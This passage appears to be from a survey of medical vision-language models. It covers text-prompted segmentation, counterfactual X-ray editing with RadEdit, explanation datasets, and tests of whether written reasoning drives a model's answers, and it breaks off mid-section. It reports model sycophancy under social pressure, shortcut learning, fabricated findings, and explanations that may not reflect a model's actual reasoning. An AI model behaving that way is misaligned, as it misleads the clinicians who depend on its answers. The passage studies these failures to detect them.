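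PSF-Med shows why such models need testing on data from other hospitals. It tests two versions of MedGemma 4B adapted with LoRA, one in five layers and the other in all 34. The 34-layer version was the most consistent on MIMIC-CXR, where 3.3% of paraphrases changed its answer, but its accuracy on the Spanish X-rays was 40.0%, below the original model's 59.0%. The five-layer version changed its answer for 4.2% of paraphrases on MIMIC-CXR and was 82.1% accurate on the Spanish X-rays.

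**Filtering social cues.** In *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025) proposed VIPER, a prompt that first tells the model to summarise the objective medical facts and leave out opinions, emotional appeals and claims of authority. It then tells the model to answer as a medical expert and cite what it sees in the image. They tested VIPER on questions selected because social pressure had already changed a model's answer. The table shows how often each model resisted the pressure.

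| Model | Expert role only | Step-by-step reasoning | VIPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.1% | 27.4% | 69.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 25.0% | 6.4% | 28.8% |
| MedGemma | 25.9% | 17.0% | 44.2% |
| LLaVA-Med | 53.7% | 39.5% | 41.5% |
| MedDR | 57.8% | 55.8% | 34.7% |

VIPER helped the first three models but did worse than a simple expert role for LLaVA-Med and MedDR. It depends on the model following a two-part instruction, which may be why it failed with some of the medical models. The user's opinion also stays in the prompt while the model writes its summary, so it can still influence which findings the model includes.

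## Outlining and editing images by text instruction

A user can prompt a model for an image instead of text. In text-prompted segmentation, the user types a phrase such as "left pleural effusion" and the model returns a mask marking every pixel, or every voxel in a 3D scan, of the named structure. A radiologist can check this mask against the scan. In text-guided editing, the user asks the model to add or remove a finding and gets an altered scan, which a researcher can use to test what a classifier relies on.

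### From a phrase to a mask

A text encoder turns the phrase into a vector $\mathbf{q}$, and an image network computes a vector $\mathbf{F}(u)$ of the same length for each voxel $u$. The mask decoder compares them:

$$p(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{F}(u)}}$$

The mask includes every voxel with $p(u)$ of at least 0.5. Suppose a voxel has the vector (2, −1). If "liver" has the vector (1, 0), the dot product is 2 and $p$ is 0.88, so the voxel is in the liver mask. If "spleen" has the vector (0, 1), the dot product is −1 and $p$ is 0.27, so the voxel is not in the spleen mask.

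In this design, the phrase influences only the last step. In *VoxTell*, Rokuss, Langenberg and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes it hard for a model to follow phrases that include a location, such as "lesion in right lung". Their model combines the text with the image features at every stage of the decoder, from coarse to fine.

The usual measure of a mask is the Dice score, which compares the model's mask $A$ with an expert's mask $B$:

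$$\mathrm{Dice}=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

If the expert marks 100 voxels, the model marks 80, and 60 of those are the same, the Dice score is (2 × 60)/(100 + 80), or 0.67. Scores range from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. In a comparison using the same training data and text encoder, VoxTell's design raised the average Dice score from 0.551 to 0.615.

### BiomedParse and its successors

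Earlier general-purpose tools such as MedSAM needed a user to draw a box around each object. Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2024) replaced the boxes with text in *BiomedParse*. They trained their model on 3.4 million combinations of image, mask and label from 45 datasets, using GPT-4 to standardise the labels and write synonyms. On 42 microscope images of the colon, a single prompt for glandular structures gave a median Dice score of 0.942. MedSAM needed 430 hand-drawn boxes to do about as well.

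BiomedParse works on 2D images and did poorly on unfamiliar 3D scans. Rokuss and colleagues compared several models on 11 CT, MRI and PET datasets that were not in VoxTell's training data.

| Model | Mean Dice |
|---|---|
| BiomedParse | 0.129 |
| SegVol | 0.304 |
| BiomedParseV2 | 0.306 |
| SAT | 0.512 |
| VoxTell | 0.709 |

Some of the older models had not been trained on certain scan types or diseases, which explains part of the gap. VoxTell also handled sentences from the radiology reports of 203 radiotherapy patients, such as "spiculated carcinoma in the left upper lobe with pleural contact". It scored 0.502 on these, whereas SAT scored 0.000 even though it had been trained on lung tumours. VoxTell was less reliable on structures absent from its training data. It scored 0.691 on oesophageal tumours and 0.258 on bladder cancer, and it performed poorly on knee anatomy.

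The strongest results on CT come from HoloCT, which Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced in *A 3D foundation model unifying CT interpretation and segmentation*. HoloCT is a language model that answers questions and writes reports as well as segmenting. When it needs a mask, it produces a special token whose internal vector serves as $\mathbf{q}$. Xie and colleagues compared it with VoxTell:

| Target | VoxTell | HoloCT |
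|---|---|---|
| 37 familiar structures and lesions, new datasets | 0.550 | 0.658 |
| 14 structures and lesions not in HoloCT's training | 0.340 | 0.414 |
| Findings described in free text, chest CT | 0.259 | 0.291 |
| Diffuse findings only | 0.149 | 0.252 |

*Medical SAM3* (2026) describes another recent model, a general-purpose segmenter retrained on 33 medical datasets.

Free-text findings remain difficult for every model. Two masks of equal size with a Dice of 0.291 share only 29% of their voxels. HoloCT's lead may also depend on training data, because VoxTell reached 0.282 on the benchmark's validation set after Rokuss and colleagues trained it further on the benchmark's examples. About a third of its masks still had a Dice below 0.05, so they essentially missed the finding. *Decouple and Reason* (2026) reports 0.253 for its method on the benchmark's private test set.

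HoloCT can supply a mask with each statement it writes, so a radiologist can see where the supposed finding is. The mask doesn't show that the model based the statement on the marked region. When Xie and colleagues blocked the language model's access to the detailed image features, its F1 for detecting lesions fell from 0.678 to 0.061. Its answers depended on those features, but the experiment blocked them for the whole scan, not just the region inside the mask.

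### When the named structure is absent

If someone asks a model to outline a tumour in a scan without one, the model should return an empty mask. A model trained only on phrases that name something present has never had to do this, and Dice scores won't show whether it can if every test image contains the requested structure.

Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedVeriSeg*, report that models in which a language model triggers the segmentation almost always draw a mask, even when the requested structure is absent. They built a benchmark of 3,014 valid requests and 3,008 requests for something absent. They also built a check that needs no further training and measures how similar the segmentation token is to each part of the image. A structure that is present tends to produce one compact area of high similarity, while an absent one tends to produce scattered patches.

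These measurements alone were right in only 57 of 101 trial cases, so when they are inconclusive, a general VLM examines the image and the similarity map. The combined check was 83.9% accurate, compared with 88.2% for medical students. Its reported precision and recall imply that it accepted about 22% of the requests for absent structures and rejected about 10% of the valid ones.

Zhao and colleagues had reported much better figures for BiomedParse's own check, which detected invalid prompts with an estimated precision of 0.93 and recall of 1.00. But their example of an invalid prompt is a request to outline brain tissue in a chest X-ray, which is far easier to reject than a request to outline a small effusion that isn't there.

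Developers can also address the problem in training. Rokuss and colleagues included prompts for absent structures, and Xie and colleagues trained HoloCT to decide whether a lesion is present before outlining it. HoloCT's average F1 for this decision was only 0.397 on nine types of lesion from outside datasets. *Multi-head automated segmentation by incorporating detection head* (2026) adds a separate detector to a segmenter that doesn't use text prompts. The detector suppresses the mask on slices where it finds no structure.

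### VoxelPrompt: a plan that can be checked

Clinicians often want a measurement based on a mask, such as how much a tumour has grown. Hoopes, Butoi and colleagues (2024), in *VoxelPrompt*, built a language agent that writes and runs short pieces of Python code to answer such requests about brain scans. For tumour growth, the sequence is roughly as follows:

1. The code passes both scans to an image encoder.
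2. The agent reads a summary of the encoded scans and plans the next instructions.
3. The code calls a segmentation network, which outlines the tumour in each scan.
4. The code computes the two volumes and the change between them.
5. The agent reads the result and puts it into a sentence.

If VoxelPrompt reports that a tumour grew by 40%, its code has computed that figure from two masks, much as the final layer of a concept bottleneck model computes a diagnosis from concepts. A radiologist can open the masks, check that they show the same lesion, and recompute the volumes. If one mask includes swelling around the tumour, the radiologist can see the error and correct the figure. A model that only writes "the tumour has grown by 40%" provides no intermediate result to inspect, and any reasons it adds may not reflect how it produced the figure.

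The agent instructs the segmentation network through a vector that people can't read, so a user can't tell from the code alone what the network outlined and has to look at the mask. Some tasks, such as describing a lesion's location or brightness, involve no measurement. For these, VoxelPrompt's agent reads the encoded scan and writes the answer directly, which leaves little to check.

Hoopes and colleagues trained 17 networks, each to segment a single structure or type of lesion, and VoxelPrompt matched or exceeded 13 of them. On 102 cases that required a description of a lesion, it was 89.0% accurate, compared with 89.3% for specialised classifiers. The test prompts were the same as or similar to those in training, and the tasks covered only the brain, so the results don't show how well the agent plans when a request is unfamiliar.

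### Removing a finding with RadEdit

Most text-guided editors use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. To create an X-ray, the model starts with random noise and removes a little at a time, with a text prompt influencing each step. To edit an existing X-ray, it starts with a noisy version of that image instead.

Editing an image with a text prompt alone often changes too much. Pneumothoraces and chest drains often appear together in the training images, so a model asked to remove a pneumothorax may also remove the drain. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) prevents this with an edit mask over what should change and a keep mask over what must stay.

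1. The method adds increasing amounts of noise to the original X-ray. It stores each noisy version, along with the information needed to get back to the original.
2. Starting from the noisiest version, the diffusion model predicts the noise twice, with the prompt ($\epsilon_c$) and without it ($\epsilon_0$). The prompt might be "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a standard phrase for a normal chest.
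3. Inside the edit mask, the method exaggerates the effect of the prompt by using $\epsilon_0+w(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_0)$, with $w=15$. If the two predictions at some point are 0.20 and 0.22, the result is 0.50. Outside the edit mask, it uses $\epsilon_0$.
4. The method removes some of the predicted noise, then replaces everything inside the keep mask with the stored version of the original at the same noise level.
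5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until no noise remains.
6. A contrastive model compares the change in the image with the change in the description, and the method discards edits that match poorly.

Areas outside both masks can change slightly, which avoids a visible seam around the edit.

### What an edited image explains

Pérez-García and colleagues used RadEdit to stress-test classifiers trained on deliberately biased data. In one test, all the COVID-19 images came from one collection and all the images without COVID-19 from another, so a classifier could learn to recognise the collection. In the other test, nearly every patient with a chest drain also had a pneumothorax. They then removed the disease from the images but kept the misleading clue. As a control, they also tested more suitably trained classifiers.

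| Edit | Classifier | Accuracy, real images | Accuracy, edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 removed, collection's markings kept | Biased | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| | Control | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Pneumothorax removed, drain kept | Biased | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| | Control | 93.7% | 81.7% |

None of the edited images should show the disease, yet the biased classifiers reported it in 94.5% and 82.1% of them. The controls did much better on the same images, so poor editing probably did not cause most of the failures. LADDER had shown that a classifier can miss a pneumothorax when there is no tube. RadEdit shows the reverse error, in which a classifier reports a pneumothorax because there is a drain.

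The same comparison can explain a single prediction. If $x$ is the original image and $x'$ the edited one, the effect of the finding on the predicted probability of disease $y$ is

$$\Delta=P(y\mid x)-P(y\mid x')$$

Suppose a classifier gives a chest image a 0.94 probability of pneumothorax. Editing the pneumothorax out of the image lowers the probability to 0.91, while editing out only the drain lowers it to 0.30. The prediction depended mainly on the drain. A saliency map might not show this, since the drain and the pneumothorax can occupy the same part of the chest. If removing a finding changes the classifier's answer, the answer depended on that finding, provided that the edit changed nothing else. One benchmark of explanations uses RadEdit in this way to select its test cases.

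*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) added single findings to normal chest X-rays to test four pretrained models. Adding one finding also raised the models' scores for others. For example, adding a lung mass raised the scores that Ark+, a large chest X-ray model, gave to every other finding tested. Training a new classifier on a mixture of real and edited images largely removed this effect. However, because each edited image had only one added finding, the new classifier tended to miss one finding when another was present.

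### Where edits go wrong

An editor may change more than the user asked for. When two radiology readers assessed 800 of RoentMod's images, they found an enlarged heart in 35–50% of those meant to show some other finding, and in 92% of those meant to show pulmonary oedema. Oedema often accompanies an enlarged heart, but most of the other findings don't explain one. If the user asks for pneumonia and a classifier predicts an enlarged heart, it may therefore be right about the edited image, but the test would wrongly count the prediction as evidence of a shortcut.

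Edits can also alter image features that indicate a patient's race or age. In *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation*, Min, You and colleagues (2026) used one network to predict patients' recorded race from X-rays and another to predict their age. After editing with RadEdit, the AUROC for race fell from 0.996 to 0.803, and the correlation between predicted and true age fell from 0.89 to 0.48. RadEdit had only rough masks in this test, based on where each finding usually occurs. With Min and colleagues' own editor, InstructX2X, the figures were 0.977 and 0.83. They attribute this to restricting edits to relevant regions, but without that restriction the figures were still 0.962 and 0.82.

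*Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (Afaq and Raza, 2026) tests several editors on the same 2,400 requests. The paper's own editor restores the original pixels everywhere outside a learned mask. To count as valid, an edit had to make the requested change, leave other findings and devices unchanged, and produce an image without visible flaws.

| Editor | Requested change made | Unintended change | Valid edit |
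|---|---|---|---|
| RadEdit | 92.0% | 7.0% | 82.7% |
| InstructX2X | 92.8% | 8.0% | 79.1% |
| PRISM | 93.2% | 9.0% | 78.3% |
| Afaq and Raza's | 97.4% | 0.8% | 93.5% |

Two readers who did not know which editor had made each image reached similar figures on 240 of the requests, judging 82.1% of RadEdit's edits and 93.3% of the new editor's to be valid. RadEdit did better than InstructX2X here but worse in Min and colleagues' test, so the ranking depends on what a test measures.

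Editing can leave artefacts that affect a classifier. Pérez-García and colleagues found that DiffEdit, an older method, left sharp edges around the edited area, and that LANCE, which uses no mask, moved the borders of the lungs. Other traces may be invisible to people, as Cooke and colleagues acknowledge. Two of the models they tested tended to report oedema on edited X-rays whatever finding RoentMod had added. RoentMod did sometimes add oedema when the instruction didn't request it, but the models may also have reacted to traces of the editing itself. Radiology readers judged 93% of the images realistic, but this doesn't rule out traces they couldn't see. A useful control is to run the editor with an instruction that should change nothing and check whether the classifier's prediction changes.

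Some findings are hard to add to an image. RoentMod produced lung nodules in only 70% of the images that should have had them and emphysema in 76%, and Cooke and colleagues dropped both from their later experiments. RoentMod drew hernias in 99% of cases even though they are uncommon on chest X-rays, so rarity isn't the only obstacle. Small or subtle changes seem to be harder. Pérez-García and colleagues point out that the text encoder has to represent the named disease well and the diffusion model has to capture its fine detail, and both are less likely for a disease with few training examples. Afaq and Raza report high success rates, but only for six common findings. Their editor did worst at removing atelectasis, where 87.5% of edits were valid.

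## Models that write explanations of their diagnoses

Feature names and edited images help a researcher work out what a model relies on. A model can also state its own reasons, in a natural language explanation (NLE) such as "Subtle lower lobe opacities may reflect atelectasis." To train a model to do this, developers usually collect explanations that people have written and train a language decoder to reproduce them. The loss is the standard one for generating text:

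$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t\log P(w_t\mid w_{<t},x,y)$$

Here $w_t$ is the next word or part of a word in the human explanation, $w_{<t}$ is the text before it, $x$ is the image and $y$ is the diagnosis. The loss is low when the decoder predicts what the person wrote, regardless of how the model reached the diagnosis.

### e-ViL and the first common test

By 2021 several groups had trained such models on everyday photographs, but each rated the explanations in its own way. *e-ViL* (2021) compared four models on three datasets with a single procedure. It separates the task score $S_T$, usually accuracy, from the explanation score $S_E$, the average rating of the explanations that accompany correct answers. The overall score is their product:

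$$S_O=S_T\times S_E$$

A model that answers 80% of questions correctly and has an explanation score of 0.70 gets 0.56 overall.

The raters were crowd workers who first answered the question themselves, and their ratings counted only if they got it right. They then judged whether the explanation justified the answer, where "yes" was worth 1, "weak yes" 2/3, "weak no" 1/3 and "no" 0. The best model's explanations averaged 68.5% and the human-written ones 79.3%.

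One of the four models, RVT, received only a list of the objects detected in the picture. Its explanations scored 62.8, higher than those of two models that used full image features (59.2 and 60.1). RVT's language model, GPT-2, could evidently write convincing explanations with very little visual information.

The benchmark also gives no credit for explaining a wrong answer, even if the explanation accurately reports the bad evidence behind the model's diagnosis. *e-ViL* left faithfulness to future work.

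### Taking explanations from radiology reports

Paying radiologists to write tens of thousands of explanations for a dataset is too expensive. Kayser and colleagues realised that the reports in MIMIC-CXR already contained explanations, and in 2022 they released MIMIC-NLE, the first collection of explanations for medical images. They selected the sentences from the reports in five steps.

1. They took the findings and impression sections, which gave 1.38 million pairs of an image and a sentence. They dropped sentences with anonymised text and those with words that suggested the patient's history, a recommendation or technical details, such as "prior", "recommend" and "CT". About a million pairs remained.
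2. The CheXbert software labelled the findings in each sentence.
3. With a radiologist, they drew a graph of which findings can be evidence for which diagnoses. Consolidation, for example, is evidence for pneumonia. They left out ambiguous pairs such as consolidation and atelectasis, where one may explain the other or a third finding may explain both.
4. Twelve rules based on the graph picked out the explanations. For less reliable combinations, the sentence also needed a phrase such as "compatible with" or "worrisome for". This left 43,612 pairs.
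5. They removed duplicates and studies without a frontal X-ray, which left 38,003.

One of the team checked 100 of the explanations and judged 92 correct. However, the explanations are repetitive. In 77% of them, the only evidence that CheXbert detected was "lung opacity". In another 15% it detected none, sometimes because the explanation contained none. Rio-Torto and colleagues give the example "Findings most consistent with moderate pulmonary edema", which only restates the diagnosis.

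Kayser and colleagues trained three models on this material. In each, a DenseNet-121 image network classified ten diagnoses as negative, uncertain or positive. For each positive or uncertain diagnosis, a decoder wrote an explanation from the image features, the full set of predictions and the name of the diagnosis. The researchers also trained the classifier on the explanation loss to encourage it to learn features that support the right reasons. The benefit was doubtful, since the classifier's AUROC was 0.652 on its own and 0.664, 0.646 and 0.625 in the three explaining models.

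An emergency doctor then rated explanations for 50 X-rays from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good) without knowing who or what had written them. The best model's explanations averaged 2.90, but the radiologists' sentences averaged only 3.20. The doctor had neither the patients' histories nor the earlier scans that some of the sentences mentioned.

A second version of the dataset, described in *Language as interface to medical image representation learning*, addresses both problems. It contains 54,378 explanations, which come with the patient's age, sex and reason for the scan. To build it, Kayser removed all sentences that compared the X-ray with an earlier one, which made up nearly half of the candidates (72,144 of 153,938).

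### Reasons that belong to someone else

Even with cleaner data, the model still learns to give radiologists' reasons instead of its own. During training, the decoders in MIMIC-NLE received the correct diagnosis instead of the classifier's prediction, so they were never trained to explain a wrong prediction. Yet developers most need to know the model's real reasons when it is wrong. The evaluation could not show this weakness because Kayser and colleagues, like *e-ViL*, scored only explanations of correct predictions.

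Blasko (2024), in *Multimodal Modeling of Chest X-rays*, measured how well a model could write explanations without the X-ray. He trained BioGPT, a biomedical language model, to write an explanation from only a prompt such as "Evidence for atelectasis". ROUGE-L in the table measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share.

| Model | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| BioGPT without the X-ray | 0.105 | 0.159 |
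| BioGPT with an image encoder | 0.194 | 0.206 |
| Blasko's main model | 0.231 | 0.303 |

The model without the X-ray scored roughly half as high as the main model, but Blasko found its explanations convincing. A reader who saw only the text would have had little reason to suspect that it was written without the X-ray.

### Writing the reasons before the answer

Blasko addressed this by making the diagnosis depend on the explanation. His system writes an explanation for every possible diagnosis, including those the patient does not have. A second network, the critic, scores how well each explanation matches the X-ray, and a good match counts as a positive diagnosis. The critic distinguished matching pairs of X-ray and explanation from mismatched ones with an AUROC of 0.845 for explanations from the main model and 0.550 for explanations written without the X-ray. The full system was about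 as accurate as a leading chest X-ray classifier.

Blasko calls these explanations faithful by design. The text does affect the diagnosis, but it usually names the disease as well as the evidence, so the critic could match the X-ray to the word "atelectasis" and ignore the rest. The model without the X-ray scored low even though its text also follows the disease's name, which suggests that the critic did not rely much on names at first. But Blasko then trained the whole system on diagnosis, which may have made the critic rely on names more.

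In his thesis, Kayser also tried putting the explanation first. He trained two versions of a model with a 1-billion-parameter language decoder. One learned to answer yes or no, and the other to reply with the radiologist's explanation whenever there was one. On MIMIC-CXR, their average AUROCs were almost the same (0.786 and 0.788). On images from other sources, the explaining version scored higher, with 0.911 against 0.878 on CheXpert and 0.839 against 0.785 on a pneumonia collection.

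This is good evidence that explanations are useful training material, but not that the model reaches its answer by reasoning. Kayser calculated the AUROC from the probability the model assigned to the fixed reply "There is no evidence." The model could assign that probability without writing an explanation, so the improvement must have come from the training.

### WeNLEX: matching the classifier's view of the image

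In WeNLEX, Rio-Torto and colleagues stopped asking the model to reproduce a particular radiologist's sentence for each X-ray. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should contain enough information to recreate what the classifier found in the image. Training works as follows:

1. The classifier, again DenseNet-121, processes the X-ray and makes its predictions.
2. For each predicted diagnosis, a text encoder produces a vector of 768 numbers that represents an explanation.
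3. An image generator turns this vector into a picture.
4. The classifier processes the picture. One loss penalises differences between its internal features for the picture and for the original X-ray. Another penalises a change in the predicted diagnosis.
5. A third loss keeps the explanation vectors close to those of real explanations.

If $\phi$ gives the classifier's features, $G$ is the image generator and $\mathbf{e}_1,\ldots,\mathbf{e}_K$ are the explanation vectors for one X-ray, the feature loss is

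$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}=\Big\lVert\phi(x)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\phi\big(G(\mathbf{e}_k)\big)\Big\rVert$$

The formula averages over the explanations because the features of the original X-ray reflect all its findings together.

The third loss, maximum mean discrepancy, compares two groups of vectors instead of matching them in pairs:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\overline{k(\mathbf{e},\mathbf{e}')}+\overline{k(\mathbf{r},\mathbf{r}')}-2\,\overline{k(\mathbf{e},\mathbf{r})}$$

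The vectors $\mathbf{e}$ come from the model and the vectors $\mathbf{r}$ from real explanations, and the bars denote averages. The similarity $k$ equals 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. With one vector in each group and a similarity of 0.2 between them, the result is 1 + 1 − 0.4 = 1.6. If the two vectors were identical, it would be 0.

The loss compares groups, so individual X-rays don't need their own explanations. Five real explanations per diagnosis were enough, and using 10 or 20 made little difference. However, the text encoder and decoder had already learned radiological language from a large collection of other reports.

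A developer can change the style of the explanations by replacing those few examples. Rio-Torto and colleagues had GPT-4o simplify the examples for patients, which lowered the reading level from college to tenth grade but also lost some of the meaning. In one explanation, "basilar opacity" became "widened areas", and "atelectasis or scarring" became "barely visible".

### Is WeNLEX more faithful?

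Rio-Torto and colleagues tested faithfulness in two ways. In the first, CheXagent marked the part of the X-ray that the explanation described, and the researchers covered that part to see whether the classifier's decision changed. In the second, they compared the evidence in the text with the evidence labels the classifier had predicted.

They also measured simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's output from its explanation. Ideally the observer would be a person, but they used CheXagent. In the table, "imitation" is an earlier model trained to reproduce radiologists' explanations.

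| Measure | Imitation | WeNLEX without image matching | WeNLEX, fixed classifier | WeNLEX, classifier trained too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed by covering the region | 97.6% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 95.7% |
| Average change in the classifier's raw score | 0.565 | 0.319 | 0.333 | 0.320 |
| Agreement on evidence (F1, out of 100) | 10.4 | 7.6 | 9.4 | 10.6 |
| Output predicted from the text alone | 90.0% | 86.9% | 90.5% | 91.2% |
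| Output predicted from image and text | 88.3% | 89.2% | 88.8% | 86.9% |

The two middle columns give the fairest comparison because both models in them explain the same classifier. Image matching improved agreement on evidence and made the output easier to predict from the text, but it had almost no effect on the covering test. The imitation model, the kind WeNLEX was supposed to improve on, did best on both measures of that test. Covering the region changed over 90% of decisions in every column, so the classifiers may simply react badly to any covered area. Covering random areas of the same size would help check this.

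Agreement on evidence was poor throughout. The average gives rare kinds of evidence as much weight as lung opacity, which partly explains the low score, but an F1 of about 10 is still weak support for calling the explanations faithful.

The simulatability scores are high because CheXagent had to classify whether a diagnosis was present according to the text, and the text often names the diagnosis. An observer who reads "may represent atelectasis" can predict the classifier's output without learning why the classifier produced it. Adding the text to the image did help, raising CheXagent's success from 79.9% to 86.9% for the version that also trained the classifier. Its classifier was also more accurate than the fixed one (an AUROC of 0.673, compared with 0.651).

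Even a perfect feature match would show only that the explanation vector contains enough information to recreate the features, not that the text states the cause of the diagnosis. Suppose a classifier, like the biased one in the RadEdit experiment, detects pneumothorax from the chest drain. An explanation vector that represents both the drain and the collapsed lung could produce a picture with matching features without showing which of the two the classifier used. Editing the drain and the lung separately would show this.

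The losses also apply to the vector rather than the sentence, which WeNLEX decodes from the vector only after training. The image generator could use details in the vector that the sentence leaves out. A stricter test would generate the image from the finished sentence, and could then change one finding in the sentence and check whether the classifier's prediction changed accordingly.

### Linking each step to a place in the image

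A reader can check an explanation more easily if it shows where the evidence is. For *S-Chain* (Le-Duc, Nguyen et al., 2025), three doctors annotated about 12,000 brain MRI slices for dementia, which took around 2,100 hours. Each example has four steps: boxes around the relevant regions, a description of what they show, a grade on standard scales for brain shrinkage, and the diagnosis (no dementia, mild or moderate). A model trained on these examples writes all four steps in order, giving the boxes as coordinates.

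The table shows diagnostic accuracy after training on the answer alone and after training on all four steps. Always choosing the most common diagnosis would score 36%.

| Model | Answer only | All four steps |
|---|---|---|
| ExGra-Med (medical) | 49.4% | 60.4% |
| LLaVA-Med (medical) | 46.8% | 55.7% |
| MedGemma (medical) | 45.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| InternVL2.5 | 50.5% | 53.4% |

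The doctors' steps also led to scores about 4 to 5 points higher than steps written by GPT-4.1, which included fabricated findings even though the model had been given the correct diagnosis. For one slice, GPT-4.1 described a lesion pressing on the surrounding brain, where the doctors had found only a widened fissure.

The dataset is effectively much smaller than its image count, because the slices come from 64 patients and slices from one patient look alike. Only nine of these patients are in the test set, so a gain of a few points could depend on one or two of them.

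Training on the doctors' boxes greatly improved localisation, but from a very low level. For ExGra-Med, the average overlap between predicted and expert boxes, as a share of their combined area, rose from 4.3% with GPT-4.1's steps to 25.3% with the doctors' boxes. At 25.3%, two boxes of equal size would each cover only about 40% of the other.

Le-Duc and colleagues then gave ExGra-Med the doctors' steps to see which ones mattered. Correct boxes alone raised diagnostic accuracy by only about 2 points, but correct boxes and descriptions together raised it to 99%. The model evidently uses the description when it writes the diagnosis, though the doctors' wording may have been so closely tied to each diagnosis that it left the model little to decide.

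The boxes had less influence. Accuracy was 62% with the correct boxes given as coordinates in the text, and 73% with the same regions highlighted on the image. A description with coordinates next to it may therefore not be based on that part of the scan. An extra loss that pulled the description's internal vector towards the image tokens inside the boxes raised accuracy from 60.4% to 62.5%.

For localisation alone, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) report much stronger results in *MEDIC-AD*. Their model adds a heat map to its answer. The heat maps' overlap with expert outlines was 79.8% on chest X-rays and 97.2% on retinal scans, compared with 12.4% and 2.1% for Citrus-V, another medical model. Park and colleagues had trained the heat maps on parts of the same collections, which may explain some of the lead.

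As with HoloCT's masks, an accurate heat map does not show that the text depends on the highlighted region. A separate network produces the map from image features and special tokens that the language model also receives, so either output could be wrong without affecting the other. A better test of visual grounding would be to cover the highlighted region and see whether the text changes.

### How well the scores agree with clinicians

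Most studies score explanations by comparing them with what a person wrote. Word-overlap measures are easy to compute but treat all words as about equally important. Changing "left" to "right" in "Opacity at the left base likely reflects atelectasis" makes the sentence wrong, even though seven of its eight words match. "Increased density in the left lower lobe suggests partial collapse" could describe the same X-ray as the original sentence, but only two of its ten words match.

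Of the measures compared in *e-ViL*, BERTScore agreed best with human ratings, but its correlation with the ratings of 3,566 explanations was only 0.293. On the dataset that required the most common sense, the correlation was 0.138. The raters were crowd workers, and the images were everyday photographs.

For chest X-rays, Kayser and colleagues introduced CLEV (clinical evidence), the share of explanations that mention exactly the same evidence labels as the radiologist's sentence. The table compares it with two measures of text similarity and with the emergency doctor's ratings.

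| Model | CLEV | BERTScore | METEOR | Doctor's rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATCHET | 74.7 | 77.6 | 14.1 | 2.90 |
| DPT | 74.9 | 77.3 | 11.3 | 2.66 |
| TieNet | 78.0 | 78.0 | 12.4 | 2.60 |

TieNet scored highest on CLEV and BERTScore, but the doctor ranked it last. It often wrote generic sentences about opacities, which scored well on CLEV because opacity is the evidence in most of the dataset. The doctor's favourite scored highest on METEOR, which measures word overlap more flexibly than BLEU, but three models are too few to show that METEOR is reliable.

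The doctor's ratings are also unreliable. When a radiologist rated the same explanations, the reliability of a single rating was 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Even on explanations that both doctors had rated clearly good or clearly bad, Kayser found a kappa of only 0.46. The doctors agreed somewhat more on the radiologists' sentences than on the models'. With ratings this noisy, the difference between 2.60 and 2.66 is not meaningful, and even the gap between the best model and the radiologists is uncertain. Ratings also can't show whether an explanation helps a clinician decide, which takes a user study.

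Researchers also use newer measures such as GREEN, or ask a general model for a score. Park and colleagues used both approaches to evaluate descriptions of how chest X-rays from 300 hospital patients had changed since an earlier scan. MEDIC-AD scored 0.020 on GREEN, 0.430 on RaTEScore and 0.291 when rated by GPT-4o. Lingshu, the model it was built on, scored 0.009, 0.359 and 0.177. MEDIC-AD did better on all three, but how good either model looks depends heavily on the measure, and only clinicians' ratings of the same texts could show which measure is right.

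## Testing whether the written reasoning drives the answer

A model that writes its reasoning (its "chain of thought") before its answer, like the ones Le-Duc and colleagues trained, may or may not use that reasoning to reach the answer. The decoder also has access to the image tokens when it predicts the answer, so it may rely on the image and the question alone. In that case, the reasoning only justifies an answer the model would have given anyway. Reading the reasoning won't reveal whether the model used it. An experimenter can find out more by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

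### Editing a step

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed this test on text-only models in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They inserted a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning a 175-billion-parameter model had written, let the model continue from there and asked for the answer again. They also cut the reasoning short at different points. If the answer stays the same despite these changes, the model probably isn't using the reasoning.

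Writing out the reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. On seven of eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one, perhaps because the larger model could already answer without reasoning. Lanham and colleagues point out that their tests can rule out some kinds of unfaithfulness but can't establish faithfulness.

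An inserted mistake may also change the answer by confusing the model. A more informative edit implies one particular new answer, so the experimenter can check whether the model gives it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses such edits on text-only models. *Position, Not Provenance* uses them in medical imaging, with a method called CoT-Mediate.

### One question through CoT-Mediate

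An invented chest X-ray shows how the method works.

1. The model receives the X-ray and the question "Is the effusion on the left?" It writes "Fluid has collected at the base of the left lung" and answers "yes".
2. GPT-4o-mini changes one clinical detail in the reasoning. Here it replaces "left" with "right". In other cases it might change whether a finding is present, or its severity, size, location, density or diagnosis.
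3. GPT-4o-mini also gives the answer that the edited text implies, which is "no". If the implied answer matched the model's own, the item would not count. For the question "Is there an effusion?", for example, the same edit would leave the answer at "yes".
4. The experimenters insert the edited text in two ways. As outside evidence, it appears in a new prompt after the label "Evidence:", with an instruction to base the answer only on that text. As the model's own words, it goes where the model's reasoning would normally be, and the model writes only the answer.
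5. If the model now answers "no", the outcome is "faithful mediation". If it still answers "yes", the outcome is "decoupled". Any other reply is "incoherent".

The mediation faithfulness score is the share of eligible items on which the model gives the implied answer:

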